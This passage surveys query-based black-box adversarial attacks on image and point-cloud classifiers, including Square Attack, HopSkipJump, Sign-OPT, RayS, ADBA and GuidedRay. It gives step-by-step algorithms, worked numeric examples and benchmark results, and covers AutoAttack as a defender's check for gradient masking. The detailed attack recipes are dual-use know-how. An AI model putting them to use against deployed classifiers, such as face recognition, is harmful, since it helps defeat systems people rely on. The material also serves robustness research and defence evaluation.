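Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, combined the corners with random search, a method that dates from 1963. They measured progress by the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class:

$$L = f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')$$

When $L$ falls below zero, the label is wrong. The ℓ∞ version of the attack works as follows:

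1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a random position for a square, with a side length set by a fixed schedule.
3. For each colour channel, choose up or down at random and set the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ in that channel, replacing what was there.
4. Query the network. Keep the square if $L$ is lower than before, and otherwise restore the old pattern.
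5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The perturbation stays at a corner of the box, except where the attacker clips values near black or white to the valid range. A later square can overwrite an earlier one. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA, by contrast, can't undo a bad step, because all its later steps are at right angles to it.

The side length of the square comes from the share $p$ of the image that it should cover. For an image $w$ pixels wide, the side is

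$$h = \sqrt{p\,w^2}$$

rounded to a whole number. The attack starts with $p = 0.05$, so for a 224-by-224 image the side is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 50{,}176} = 50.1$, or 50 pixels. The schedule then halves $p$ eight times over 10,000 queries, which shortens the side by a factor of about 1.4 each time.

| From query | Share of the image | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
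| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.625% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.313% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.156% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.078% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.039% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.020% | 3 |

Large squares change the scores a lot, which helps at the beginning. Near the end, they would mostly undo earlier progress, so the attacker uses smaller ones.

### Why squares

A convolutional network's first layer slides small filters over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels it covers, so its output can change most where all of those pixels have changed. An attacker who can alter only a fixed number of pixels should therefore arrange them so that a filter fits inside the altered area in as many positions as possible.

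A 3-by-3 filter fits inside a 6-by-6 square in 4 × 4 = 16 positions. Other rectangles of 36 pixels have fewer positions, with 2 × 7 = 14 in a 4-by-9 rectangle, 10 in a 3-by-12 one and none in a 2-by-18 one. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that no other shape made of the same number of whole pixels fits the filter in more positions than a square, or the nearest thing to a square when the number of pixels isn't a perfect square.

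This argument covers only the largest possible change in the first layer, so it doesn't prove that squares fool the whole network. Andriushchenko and colleagues provided better evidence by varying one part of the attack at a time. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and every version succeeded on every image.

| Shape of each change | Up or down chosen for | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
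|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered pixels | each value | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered pixels | each colour channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | each value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | each colour channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | each colour channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| square | each colour channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Random search with scattered pixels needed more than five times as many queries as the finished attack. Most of the reduction came from changing pixels in groups, and rectangles worked nearly as well as squares. The stripes mainly helped with easy images, where they cut the median number of queries by more than half. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

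### Results under one limit

The table compares untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The first row comes from tests by Moon and colleagues. The SimBA figures come from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), and the rest come from Andriushchenko and colleagues. SignHunter is a 2020 attack that estimates only the signs of the slopes.

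| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 |
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Bandits | 96.6% | 957 | 218 |
| Corner search | 98.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |

The tests used different samples of images, so small differences between rows mean little, but Square Attack's lead is large. SimBA does badly here partly because Guo and colleagues designed it to keep the ℓ2 distance small. It also does worse than Bandits, which estimates gradients, so random proposals alone don't make an attack better. Square Attack's advantage comes from choosing proposals that suit both the perturbation limit and the network.

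The query counts cover only successful attacks, which makes an attack that fails on difficult images look more efficient. With an ℓ2 limit of 5, for instance, SimBA with cosine waves averaged 651 queries on Inception-v3 and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

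Random search also suits attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Sparse-RS (Croce and colleagues) starts by randomly choosing as many pixels as the attack is allowed to change and setting each of their colour channels to its minimum or maximum. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for new ones with random colours, and keeps the swap if the loss improves. The number of pixels swapped shrinks over time, like the size of the squares in Square Attack.

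By changing 50 pixels, Sparse-RS raised the error rate of a VGG network on ImageNet to 98.2% and that of ResNet-50 to 95.8%. The best gradient attack, with full access to the networks, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Gradients help less with this task because each pixel is either changed or left alone, and a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change. The same search can produce small patches or a frame two pixels wide around the image.

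### Where random search stands now

Square Attack was still hard to beat in 2026. Krone and colleagues compared it with their own attack, RIBA, which trains two small models while attacking each image. One generates perturbations, and the other learns from the network's outputs to predict how well a perturbation will work. The attacker can then test many perturbations on the predictor between queries.

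Their tests included ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square tiles and compares them with one another instead of sliding filters over the image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each network and again set the ℓ∞ limit at 0.05.

| Attack | Inception-v3: success | Average / median queries | ViT-B/16: success | Average / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 / 1,021 | 80.4% | 1,154 / 690 |
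| Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 / 31 | 99.9% | 204 / 102 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 / 66 | 100% | 311 / 79 |

The transformer gave almost no protection against Square Attack. The median rose from 31 queries to 102, but the average fell slightly because fewer images needed a very large number of queries. Krone and colleagues suggest that the striped start, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose for convolutional networks, works poorly on transformers. That would explain the higher median, but they did not test Square Attack on the transformer with a different start.

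Neither attack is better overall. On the transformer, RIBA needed fewer queries for a typical image but more on average. It did better on a small CIFAR-10 network, where it averaged 107 queries against 147, and on the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3. But it requires much more computation between queries, which may be worthwhile when each query costs money.

Other attempts to improve on the simple acceptance rule have had mixed results. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes an attack that moves a group of candidates made of random squares. It failed on 1.2% of images on one network, compared with 0.3% for Square Attack. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) ranked Square Attack first among random searches but behind attacks that combine queries with a substitute model.

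### Testing whether a defence hides its gradients

Random search also became a standard tool for defenders. Athalye and colleagues had listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a sign of gradient masking, and Square Attack was fast enough for defenders to check for this easily.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built this check into a test suite called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so defenders can't weaken the test by tuning it badly:

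- Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual loss. The other uses a loss that doesn't change when the network multiplies all its raw scores by a constant, a trick that can make ordinary gradients vanish.
- FAB follows gradients to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack runs with 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

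Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from recently published defences. For all but one, they found lower accuracy than the defenders had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public ranking that covered more than 120 defences by 2022, uses AutoAttack to score them, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

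A 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues shows what the check can reveal. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the output jumps and its slopes are little help in predicting the effect of a larger change. The table compares this network with the adversarially trained one by Mądry and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of about 0.031.

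| Test | Accuracy, Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy, Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14% | 79.28% |
| Reported by the defenders under attack | 47.04% | 52.4% |
| Gradient descent, usual loss | 44.75% | 39.99% |
| Gradient descent, rescaled loss | 44.28% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 20.44% |
| All four attacks together | 44.04% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks gave similar results and Square Attack was weaker, as expected. On the other network, FAB caused no additional misclassifications, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. That network's defence had looked stronger than adversarial training but was much weaker.

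Square Attack can also outperform a gradient attack that was run with too few restarts. On a handwritten-digit network protected by Logit Squeezing, which penalises large raw scores, one run of projected gradient descent left accuracy at 70.6%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it to 2.6% with one run of Square Attack. Other researchers had already reached 5.0% with gradients, but only by restarting from 10,000 random points. The gradients still contained some information, but the attack failed from most starting points.

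A narrow win over gradient attacks is weaker evidence that a network only appears robust. Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest of the four attacks on all nine handwritten-digit networks that Croce and Hein tested. On the one by Mądry and colleagues, it left an accuracy of 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack. The gradients were somewhat unreliable, but the network really was robust at that perturbation limit.

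A defence that withstands Square Attack can still be vulnerable to other attacks. Square Attack has trouble with networks that add randomness, because random variation in the score can make it keep a useless square. Croce and Hein averaged 20 scores for each proposal to reduce this problem. On one randomised defence, Square Attack still left accuracy at 78.61%, while gradient descent with averaged gradients cut it to 48.81%.

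## 2018–2026: learning a direction from labels

The Boundary Attack uses each label only to decide whether to keep or discard a random step. But the discarded steps also show which directions lead back to the correct label. Attacks that used the labels from both kept and discarded steps could work out which way to move, and they needed far fewer queries.

Apart from drop-based attacks such as FastDrop, most newer label-only attacks either estimate the slope of the decision boundary at one point, or measure the distance to the boundary in different directions and look for the shortest.

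### HopSkipJump: the slope at one point

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimated the boundary's normal, which is the direction at right angles to it. Their attack starts with an input that already has the wrong label and repeats three steps:

1. Find the boundary by binary search. The attacker tests the midpoint between the original image and the current input, keeps the half of the line in which the label changes, and tests that half's midpoint next. The search ends at a point just on the wrong-label side.
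2. Estimate the normal. The attacker shifts this point a short way in each of $B$ random directions $u_b$ and sends the shifted copies to the network. Each copy gets a mark $\phi_b$, which is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
3. Step along the estimated normal, away from the boundary. In round $t$ the first step to try is the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$. The attacker halves it until the label is wrong, then starts the next round.

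The estimate in the second step is a weighted average of the random directions:

$$\hat n = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\,u_b$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average mark. The point never lies exactly on the boundary, so one mark is usually more common than the other. Subtracting $\bar\phi$ corrects for this.

In the two-pixel example used for the Boundary Attack, an input is described by its difference $(p, q)$ from the original, and the network gives the wrong label whenever $p + 2q$ is greater than 9.95. The attacker again starts from (10, 0). The first seven midpoints, from (5, 0) to (9.922, 0), get the correct label. The next three, at 9.961, 9.941 and 9.951, get wrong, correct and wrong labels, so the boundary lies between 9.941 and 9.951. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries narrow it from 10 to $10/2^{10}$, or about 0.01.

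From (9.951, 0), the attacker sends four probes of length 0.1.

| Probe direction | $p + 2q$ | Label | Mark | Mark × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | 10.15 | wrong | +1 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (−0.60, 0.80) | 10.05 | wrong | +1 | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| (−1.00, 0.00) | 9.85 | correct | −1 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| (0.28, −0.96) | 9.79 | correct | −1 | (−0.28, 0.96) |

The average mark is zero, and the last column adds up to (0.92, 2.36), which points within about 5 degrees of the true normal, (1, 2). A step of length 9.951 in that direction leads to (13.57, 9.27), which has the wrong label. A second binary search, back towards the original, finds the boundary at (4.20, 2.87), 5.09 from the original. A second round with equally inaccurate probes would reduce that distance to 4.61. The closest possible point is 4.45 away.

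The first round took 26 queries, including the second binary search. The Boundary Attack, moving inwards by 1% at a time with two queries per successful step, would need at least 134 queries to get equally close.

Chen and colleagues proved that the method converges if the attacker knows the exact normal and the step shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$ but more slowly than $1/t$. The limit is a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at right angles. The nearest point on a smooth boundary has this property, but more distant points can have it too. The step in their algorithm shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, just outside the range the proof covers.

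### Probing in fewer dimensions

Four probes are enough to estimate a direction in two dimensions, but a photograph has far more dimensions and needs more probes. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* gives a formula for the accuracy of such estimates.

 For $B$ probes at right angles to one another, and an input with $d$ values, the average squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true slope is

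$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\frac{2}{\pi}(B-1) + 1\Big)$$

A cosine of 1 means the two directions agree, and 0 means they are at right angles. The formula applies approximately to HopSkipJump's first round, which uses 100 probes, because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles to one another. It gives a typical cosine of 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image, an error of about 82 degrees, and 0.02 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an error of nearly 89 degrees. Even 0.02 is about eight times the typical cosine for a single random direction, and HopSkipJump adds more probes in later rounds.

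An attacker can improve the estimate by probing a smaller space. QEBA, an extension of HopSkipJump, draws its probes from small noise images enlarged to full size, or from broad waves like those in SimBA. A 32-by-32 noise image has 3,072 values instead of 150,528, so the cosine between the estimate and the part of the slope within that space rises sevenfold, from 0.02 to 0.14. The attacker can't estimate any part of the slope that lies in fine detail. The smaller space therefore gives a better estimate if it contains more than a seventh of the slope's length, the share that a random space of that size would contain. SimBA's success with broad waves suggests that smooth patterns contain a good deal more.

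GeoDA changes the step instead. Zheng and colleagues describe the attack as relying on the boundary being nearly flat close to ordinary images. If the boundary is flat, its nearest point lies along the normal from the original image, so the attacker can estimate the normal at the boundary, return to the original and move along the normal from there. In the two-pixel example, the estimate (0.92, 2.36) leads to a boundary point at a distance of 4.47, compared with 5.09 after HopSkipJump's first round. If the boundary is curved, the same direction may lead to a distant boundary point or to none.

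### What HopSkipJump gained

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and OPT, another label-only attack, after equal numbers of queries. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original image for a ResNet on each dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Test | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
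| | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 7.83 | 8.21 | 2.53 |
| | 5,000 | 5.91 | 4.76 | 0.41 |
| | 20,000 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
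| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

After 5,000 queries on ImageNet, the typical change per value was about 1.5 brightness levels for the untargeted attack and about 25 for the targeted attack. The targeted figure was still 7 after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues started each targeted attack from a random image of the target class, and they suspected that a poor starting image could trap the search far from the best solution. The ImageNet results cover only 100 photographs from ten classes.

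HopSkipJump came close to white-box attacks on small images. On CIFAR-10, the targeted version needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the average distance of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner's attack achieved with gradients. On ImageNet, it did not match that attack's average distance of 0.96 within 25,000 queries.

Chen and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump on defended networks, using handwritten digits and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. It fooled a distilled network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. Against a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, it succeeded on only 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, slightly more than the 7.4% for an iterative gradient attack. The low success rate therefore reflects the network's robustness within that limit rather than a lack of information in the labels.

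### The distance to the boundary along a ray

The second idea starts from the original image instead of a point on the boundary. For a direction $\theta$, let $g(\theta)$ be the distance at which the label first changes:

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{r > 0 : F\Big(x + r\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \neq y\Big\}$$

$F$ is the network's label for an input, and $y$ is the correct label. A binary search can find $g(\theta)$ from labels alone. In the two-pixel example it takes these values:

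| Direction | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9.95 |
| (0, 1) | 4.98 |
| (1, 1) | 4.69 |
| (1, 2) | 4.45 |
| (1, −1) | the label never changes |

The smallest value of $g$ is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The label changes abruptly at the decision boundary, but $g$ usually changes gradually with direction, so an attacker can follow its slope toward smaller values.

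In OPT, Cheng and colleagues turned the direction slightly, measured the distance to the decision boundary again and compared the new distance with the old one. Turning from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) shortens the distance from 9.95 to 8.33, so the attacker should turn further that way. But each new measurement requires a binary search, which takes about ten queries if the attacker starts with a gap of 10 and wants an accuracy of 0.01.

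Sign-OPT replaces the second binary search with one query. The attacker goes the old distance, 9.95, in the new direction and checks the label. In the example, this reaches (9.90, 0.99), where $p + 2q$ is 11.88 and the label is wrong. The boundary must therefore be nearer in the new direction, though the attacker doesn't learn by how much. Sign-OPT tests many random turns this way and adds them up, with a plus sign for those that bring the boundary nearer and a minus sign for the rest. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 200 as the usual number of turns. Estimating the slope then takes 200 queries instead of 200 binary searches, although the attacker still has to search for a good step size.

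Sign-OPT's gradient estimate is very similar to HopSkipJump's, since both average random directions, each with a plus or minus sign. The main difference is that Sign-OPT keeps its test inputs at a fixed distance from the original input, while HopSkipJump scatters them around a point on the boundary.

### RayS: flipping signs in blocks

RayS searches over a limited set of directions instead of estimating a slope. Like the corner search by Moon and colleagues, it moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The attacker starts with all plus signs, flips each half of the list in turn, then each quarter, and so on, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary nearer.

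For example, suppose an image has four values, and the label becomes wrong when their changes $\delta_1$ to $\delta_4$ satisfy

$$-2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 5\delta_3 - \delta_4 > 0.9$$

| Signs flipped | New direction | Distance to the boundary | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | + + + + | 0.900 | start |
| first half | − − + + | 0.129 | keep |
| second half | − − − − | none | undo |
| value 1 | + − + + | 0.300 | undo |
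| value 2 | − + + + | 0.180 | undo |
| value 3 | − − − + | none | undo |
| value 4 | − − + − | 0.100 | keep |

The final distance, 0.100, is the smallest possible under the ℓ∞ norm. Flipping a whole block works when its values should move the same way, as in the first half. In the second half, only value 4 should flip, and flipping both values loses more than it gains.

RayS also avoids most binary searches. The attacker first tests a new direction with one query at the best distance so far. If the model still classifies that point correctly, the new direction is no better, and the attacker moves on. Only the two successful flips in the table require a binary search.

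The original RayS works only for untargeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 attacker may do better by changing some values much more than others, which isn't possible when the direction is only a list of signs.

### Triangles instead of slopes

Triangle Attack needs neither a slope nor a point on the boundary. The attacker draws a triangle between the original image, the current adversarial input and a new candidate. Let $d$ be the current distance from the original, $\beta$ the angle at the original and $\alpha$ the angle at the candidate. The law of sines gives the candidate's distance:

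$$d' = d\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha}$$

The attacker can therefore choose two angles that bring the candidate closer to the original image, and use one query to check whether the candidate is still misclassified. In the two-pixel example, starting from (10, 0) with angles of $\beta = 30°$ and $\alpha = 90°$ leads to (7.50, 4.33), at a distance of 8.66. The label there is wrong, so the attacker keeps this point. Turning the other way would lead to (7.50, −4.33), which has the correct label.

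A larger $\alpha$ brings the candidate closer but makes failure more likely. At 120° the distance would be 5.77 and the label would still be wrong. At 130° the distance would fall to 4.46, but the label would be correct. The attacker adjusts the angles during the search and chooses the triangle's plane using broad waves, which again avoids searching through fine detail.

SurFree is another geometric attack that tries directions without estimating a slope. CGBA, from 2023, looks for the boundary along a semicircle. Such attacks also differ in computing time, which query counts don't measure. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) reports that CGBA took an average of 75.2 seconds per attack on ImageNet, while a newer attack, DACES, took 25.0. On the smaller images of CIFAR-100, the two took almost the same time.

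### The same limits for every attack

The HopSkipJump table compares distances after a fixed number of queries. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues instead fixed the permitted distance and counted the queries each attack needed to get within it. They ran 13 label-only attacks, published up to 2023, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 or an ℓ2 limit of 3. For ImageNet, they used one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes.

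Untargeted attacks could use 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks 100,000. With only 10,000 queries, most targeted attacks would not have fooled the network on any image. Zheng and colleagues chose each target class from the middle of the network's ranking, so it was neither the easiest nor the hardest wrong label.

CISA had the highest success rate against ResNet-50 and used the fewest queries on average in all four combinations of norm and goal. But it uses a substitute model to find a first adversarial example and guide the search, which gives the attacker information that the other attackers lack. A version of RayS extended to targeted attacks did best among the attacks that the benchmark classes as random search.

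In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, RayS and the similar Sign Flip Attack quickly reached small perturbations, while those from OPT and Sign-OPT were still large after many queries. QEBA and two other extensions of HopSkipJump fell in between and improved at similar rates to one another. This ranking partly reflects the choice of norm, because flipping signs suits an ℓ∞ limit.

BlackboxBench reports both the mean and the median number of queries, counting only successful attacks. The two can rank attacks differently. Suppose attack A succeeds on nine images with 500 queries each and on a tenth with 9,000, for a mean of 1,350 and a median of 500. Attack B needs 600 queries for each of the first nine and fails on the tenth, so its mean and median are both 600. B has the better mean but the worse median, and neither figure reflects its failure. Images do differ this much in difficulty. Zheng and colleagues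 found some photographs that almost every attack struggled with, which they attribute to a long distance between the image and the boundary.

Most attacks needed more queries, relative to their success rate, against ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

Adversarial training mainly lowered the success rate. The attacks that still worked needed about as many queries as on an ordinary network. In targeted ℓ∞ tests on defended networks, OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, QEBA and the two related attacks succeeded on about 40%, and RayS and Sign Flip Attack succeeded on more than 70%. These rates overstate how weak adversarial training is, because one of the two trained networks was trained to resist changes of only 1/255, while the attackers could change each value by nearly eight times as much.

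### Fewer queries per comparison

BlackboxBench doesn't include the attacks published since 2024, so the evidence for them comes from their developers' own comparisons.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) noticed in *ADBA* that a RayS attacker measures distances only to compare directions. Their attacker tests two new directions at the same distance. If only one gives the wrong label, the attacker keeps that direction and records the test distance without locating the boundary. The attacker tries a shorter distance if both labels are wrong and a longer one if both are correct.

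In the four-value example, the attacker starts with a recorded distance of 1 and compares flipping the first half of the values with flipping the second half. Only flipping the first half gives the wrong label, so the attacker keeps that flip after two queries. It then compares flipping value 1 with flipping value 2. Both give the wrong label at distances of 1 and 0.5, but only flipping value 2 does at 0.25, so the attacker keeps that flip. This is a mistake, because it increases the distance to the boundary from 0.129 to 0.180. The attacker doesn't notice because it never measured the first distance. Flipping value 4 then brings the distance back to 0.129.

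The whole search takes ten queries, about as many as RayS needs to locate the boundary in its first direction to within 0.001. But it ends at 0.129, while RayS reached 0.100. Wang and colleagues accept such mistakes because checking each winner against the previous best direction would double the number of queries, and it barely improved the result in their preliminary tests.

ADBA-md, a refined version, tests at the median of the expected boundary distances, because halving the distance is not always the best choice. Each direction then has an even chance of producing a wrong label. If the two outcomes are independent, exactly one direction produces a wrong label half the time, so the attacker needs two tests per pair on average. Each test takes two queries, which gives the average of four that Wang and colleagues report.

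They tested six ImageNet classifiers and report better results than four earlier label-only attacks. Their method is for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks and assumes that the best perturbation changes every value by the maximum allowed amount. They describe this assumption as proven, but Moon and colleagues gave only experimental evidence for it in deep networks.

### Momentum and better starting points

In December 2025, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* introduced ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to Sign-OPT. The attacker keeps a second direction that accumulates earlier moves. Each round, the attacker estimates the slope at a point between the current direction and the second, then uses the estimate to update both.

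The method has a proof that the gap to the best distance shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ after $T$ rounds, so ten times as many rounds would reduce the guaranteed gap about a hundredfold. The proof requires a slope estimate that is correct on average, but the usual estimate is far too short. With 200 probes on a 224-by-224 image, the attacker has to multiply it by about 1,180 to correct the length, which also magnifies its errors. Such guarantees also depend on assumptions about the function's shape, typically that it has no false minima, and a real network's boundary may not meet them.

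ARS-OPT and a variant, PARS-OPT, needed fewer queries than 13 other attacks in tests on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a model based on CLIP, a network that links images with text. PARS-OPT takes some of its probe directions from substitute models, so it loses the advantage of working from labels alone.

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced DPAttack, which improves the starting point of a RayS-style search. RayS and ADBA start with all plus signs, whatever the image. DPAttack splits the image into blocks, measures how strong waves of different widths are in each block, and generates a starting pattern from these statistics without using any queries. It then flips signs in groups that follow the regions of the pattern, instead of cutting the list into equal parts. This reduces the problem in the second half of the four-value example, where one value should flip and its neighbour should not.

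Liu and colleagues also proved that sign searches can in principle find a direction close to the true gradient. The first result concerns random sign patterns. For a CIFAR-10 image, it gives the number of patterns that an attacker must draw for an even chance that one has a cosine of at least 0.1 with the gradient. They print the number as $1.5^{13}$, which would be about 195, but their formula gives

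$$0.693 \times e^{3072 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{13}$$

This is an upper bound, and a normal approximation suggests about 50 million. Both numbers are far too large for an attack, so the proof shows that the goal is reachable but not that a search will reach it efficiently. A second result, about searches that flip blocks, relates the accuracy of the final direction to how often the attacker chooses the wrong block.

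Liu and colleagues report that in experiments, DPAttack succeeded more often than earlier label-only attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, CLIP models and commercial services, especially with few queries.

### Reaching a chosen label

An untargeted attacker can start in almost any direction that eventually changes the label, but a targeted attacker needs one that leads to a particular class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to find directions toward a chosen class.

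The experiment used 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, with a random target class for each image. It compared each image with a photo of the target class, recorded whether each pixel value was higher or lower in the photo, and moved the image in the direction given by those signs. For comparison, it repeated the process with photos of other classes. The table shows how often the moved image was classified as the target class at one or more of 200 distances.

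| Dataset | Photo of another class | Photo of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.48% | 38.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.60% | 11.86% |
| ImageNet | 0.52% | 10.12% |

Even a photo of the target class usually fails, because taking the signs discards the size of each difference. If the original has the values (0.5, 0.5) and the target photo has (0.9, 0.55), both signs are plus, so the path leads to (0.9, 0.9) and misses the photo. On ImageNet, an attacker would need about ten independent tries on average with photos of the target class, and about 190 with photos of other classes.

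If one direction fails, similar ones tend to fail too, so trying nearly the same photo again adds little. In GuidedRay, the attacker varies the target photos, for instance by adding noise or mixing two of them, and tests each direction with a single query. Once a direction reaches the target class, the attacker uses the block flips from RayS to shorten the distance.

Yuan and colleagues compared GuidedRay with five other label-only attacks, allowing 500, 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 queries per image. GuidedRay had the highest success rate at every limit on all three datasets, and also on networks protected by adversarial training. RayS did not consistently beat earlier targeted attacks. Its good targeted results in BlackboxBench are consistent with this, because attackers there had up to 100,000 queries to find a direction that worked.

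GuidedRay needs no substitute model, but the attacker must have at least one image that the network assigns to the target class. Such an image is easy to find for a common object but may be harder to obtain when the target is a particular person in a private face-recognition system.

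## 2018–2023: deleting information instead of adding noise

Most of the attacks described so far add a pattern to the input. An attacker can instead remove something the network relies on, such as points in a 3D scan or fine detail in a photograph. This gives the attacker fewer options, because they can only remove what the input already contains. But a filter that removes added noise can't restore the missing detail.

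### Which points a network needs

A point cloud is a list of positions on an object's surface. PointNet, an early network for classifying point clouds, applies the same function to every point to compute its features, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. Deleting a point that supplies none of these values doesn't change the output, so PointNet tolerates random deletion well.

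In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) looked for the points that matter. They defined a point's contribution as how much the loss rises when the point is missing. Testing every combination is impossible, since there are about $10^{218}$ ways to choose 200 points out of 1,024. A gradient would be quicker to compute, but deletion has no gradient because a point is either in the list or not.

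Zheng and colleagues moved points to the centre of the object instead of deleting them. Points on the surface give an object its shape, but a point at the centre reveals almost nothing about the class, because every cloud has its centre in the same place. To check that the move has nearly the same effect as deletion, they took thousands of pairs of identical clouds, deleted 100 points from one copy and moved the same 100 points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both copies the same label more than 95% of the time.

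A point can move gradually, so backpropagation can compute the effect on the loss $L$. If $r_i$ is the point's distance from the centre, its score is

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{2}$$

The slope $\partial L/\partial r_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the point moves outwards, so its negative is the rate for moving inwards. If the slope stayed constant, moving the point to the centre would raise the loss by $-r_i\,\partial L/\partial r_i$. Zheng and colleagues multiply this by $r_i$ again to give extra weight to points far from the centre. For example, a point at distance 0.8 with a slope of −0.2 scores 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, while a point at distance 0.3 with a slope of −0.5 scores 0.045. Without the extra factor, they would score 0.16 and 0.15.

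The scores change as points are deleted. If two neighbouring points supply similar features, deleting one has little effect but makes the other more important. Zheng and colleagues therefore deleted the five highest-scoring points, recalculated all the scores and repeated this until 200 points were gone. They tested PointNet and two later networks, PointNet++ and DGCNN, which also compare each point with its neighbours. The test data were 3D versions of handwritten digits and ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes.

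| Network | Data | Accuracy after random deletion | Accuracy after deleting the top-scoring points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | digits | 94.8% | 49.2% |
| PointNet | ModelNet40 | 87.7% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | digits | 95–96% | 59.5% |
| PointNet++ | ModelNet40 | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | digits | 96–97% | 76.4% |
| DGCNN | ModelNet40 | 89–91% | 64.2% |

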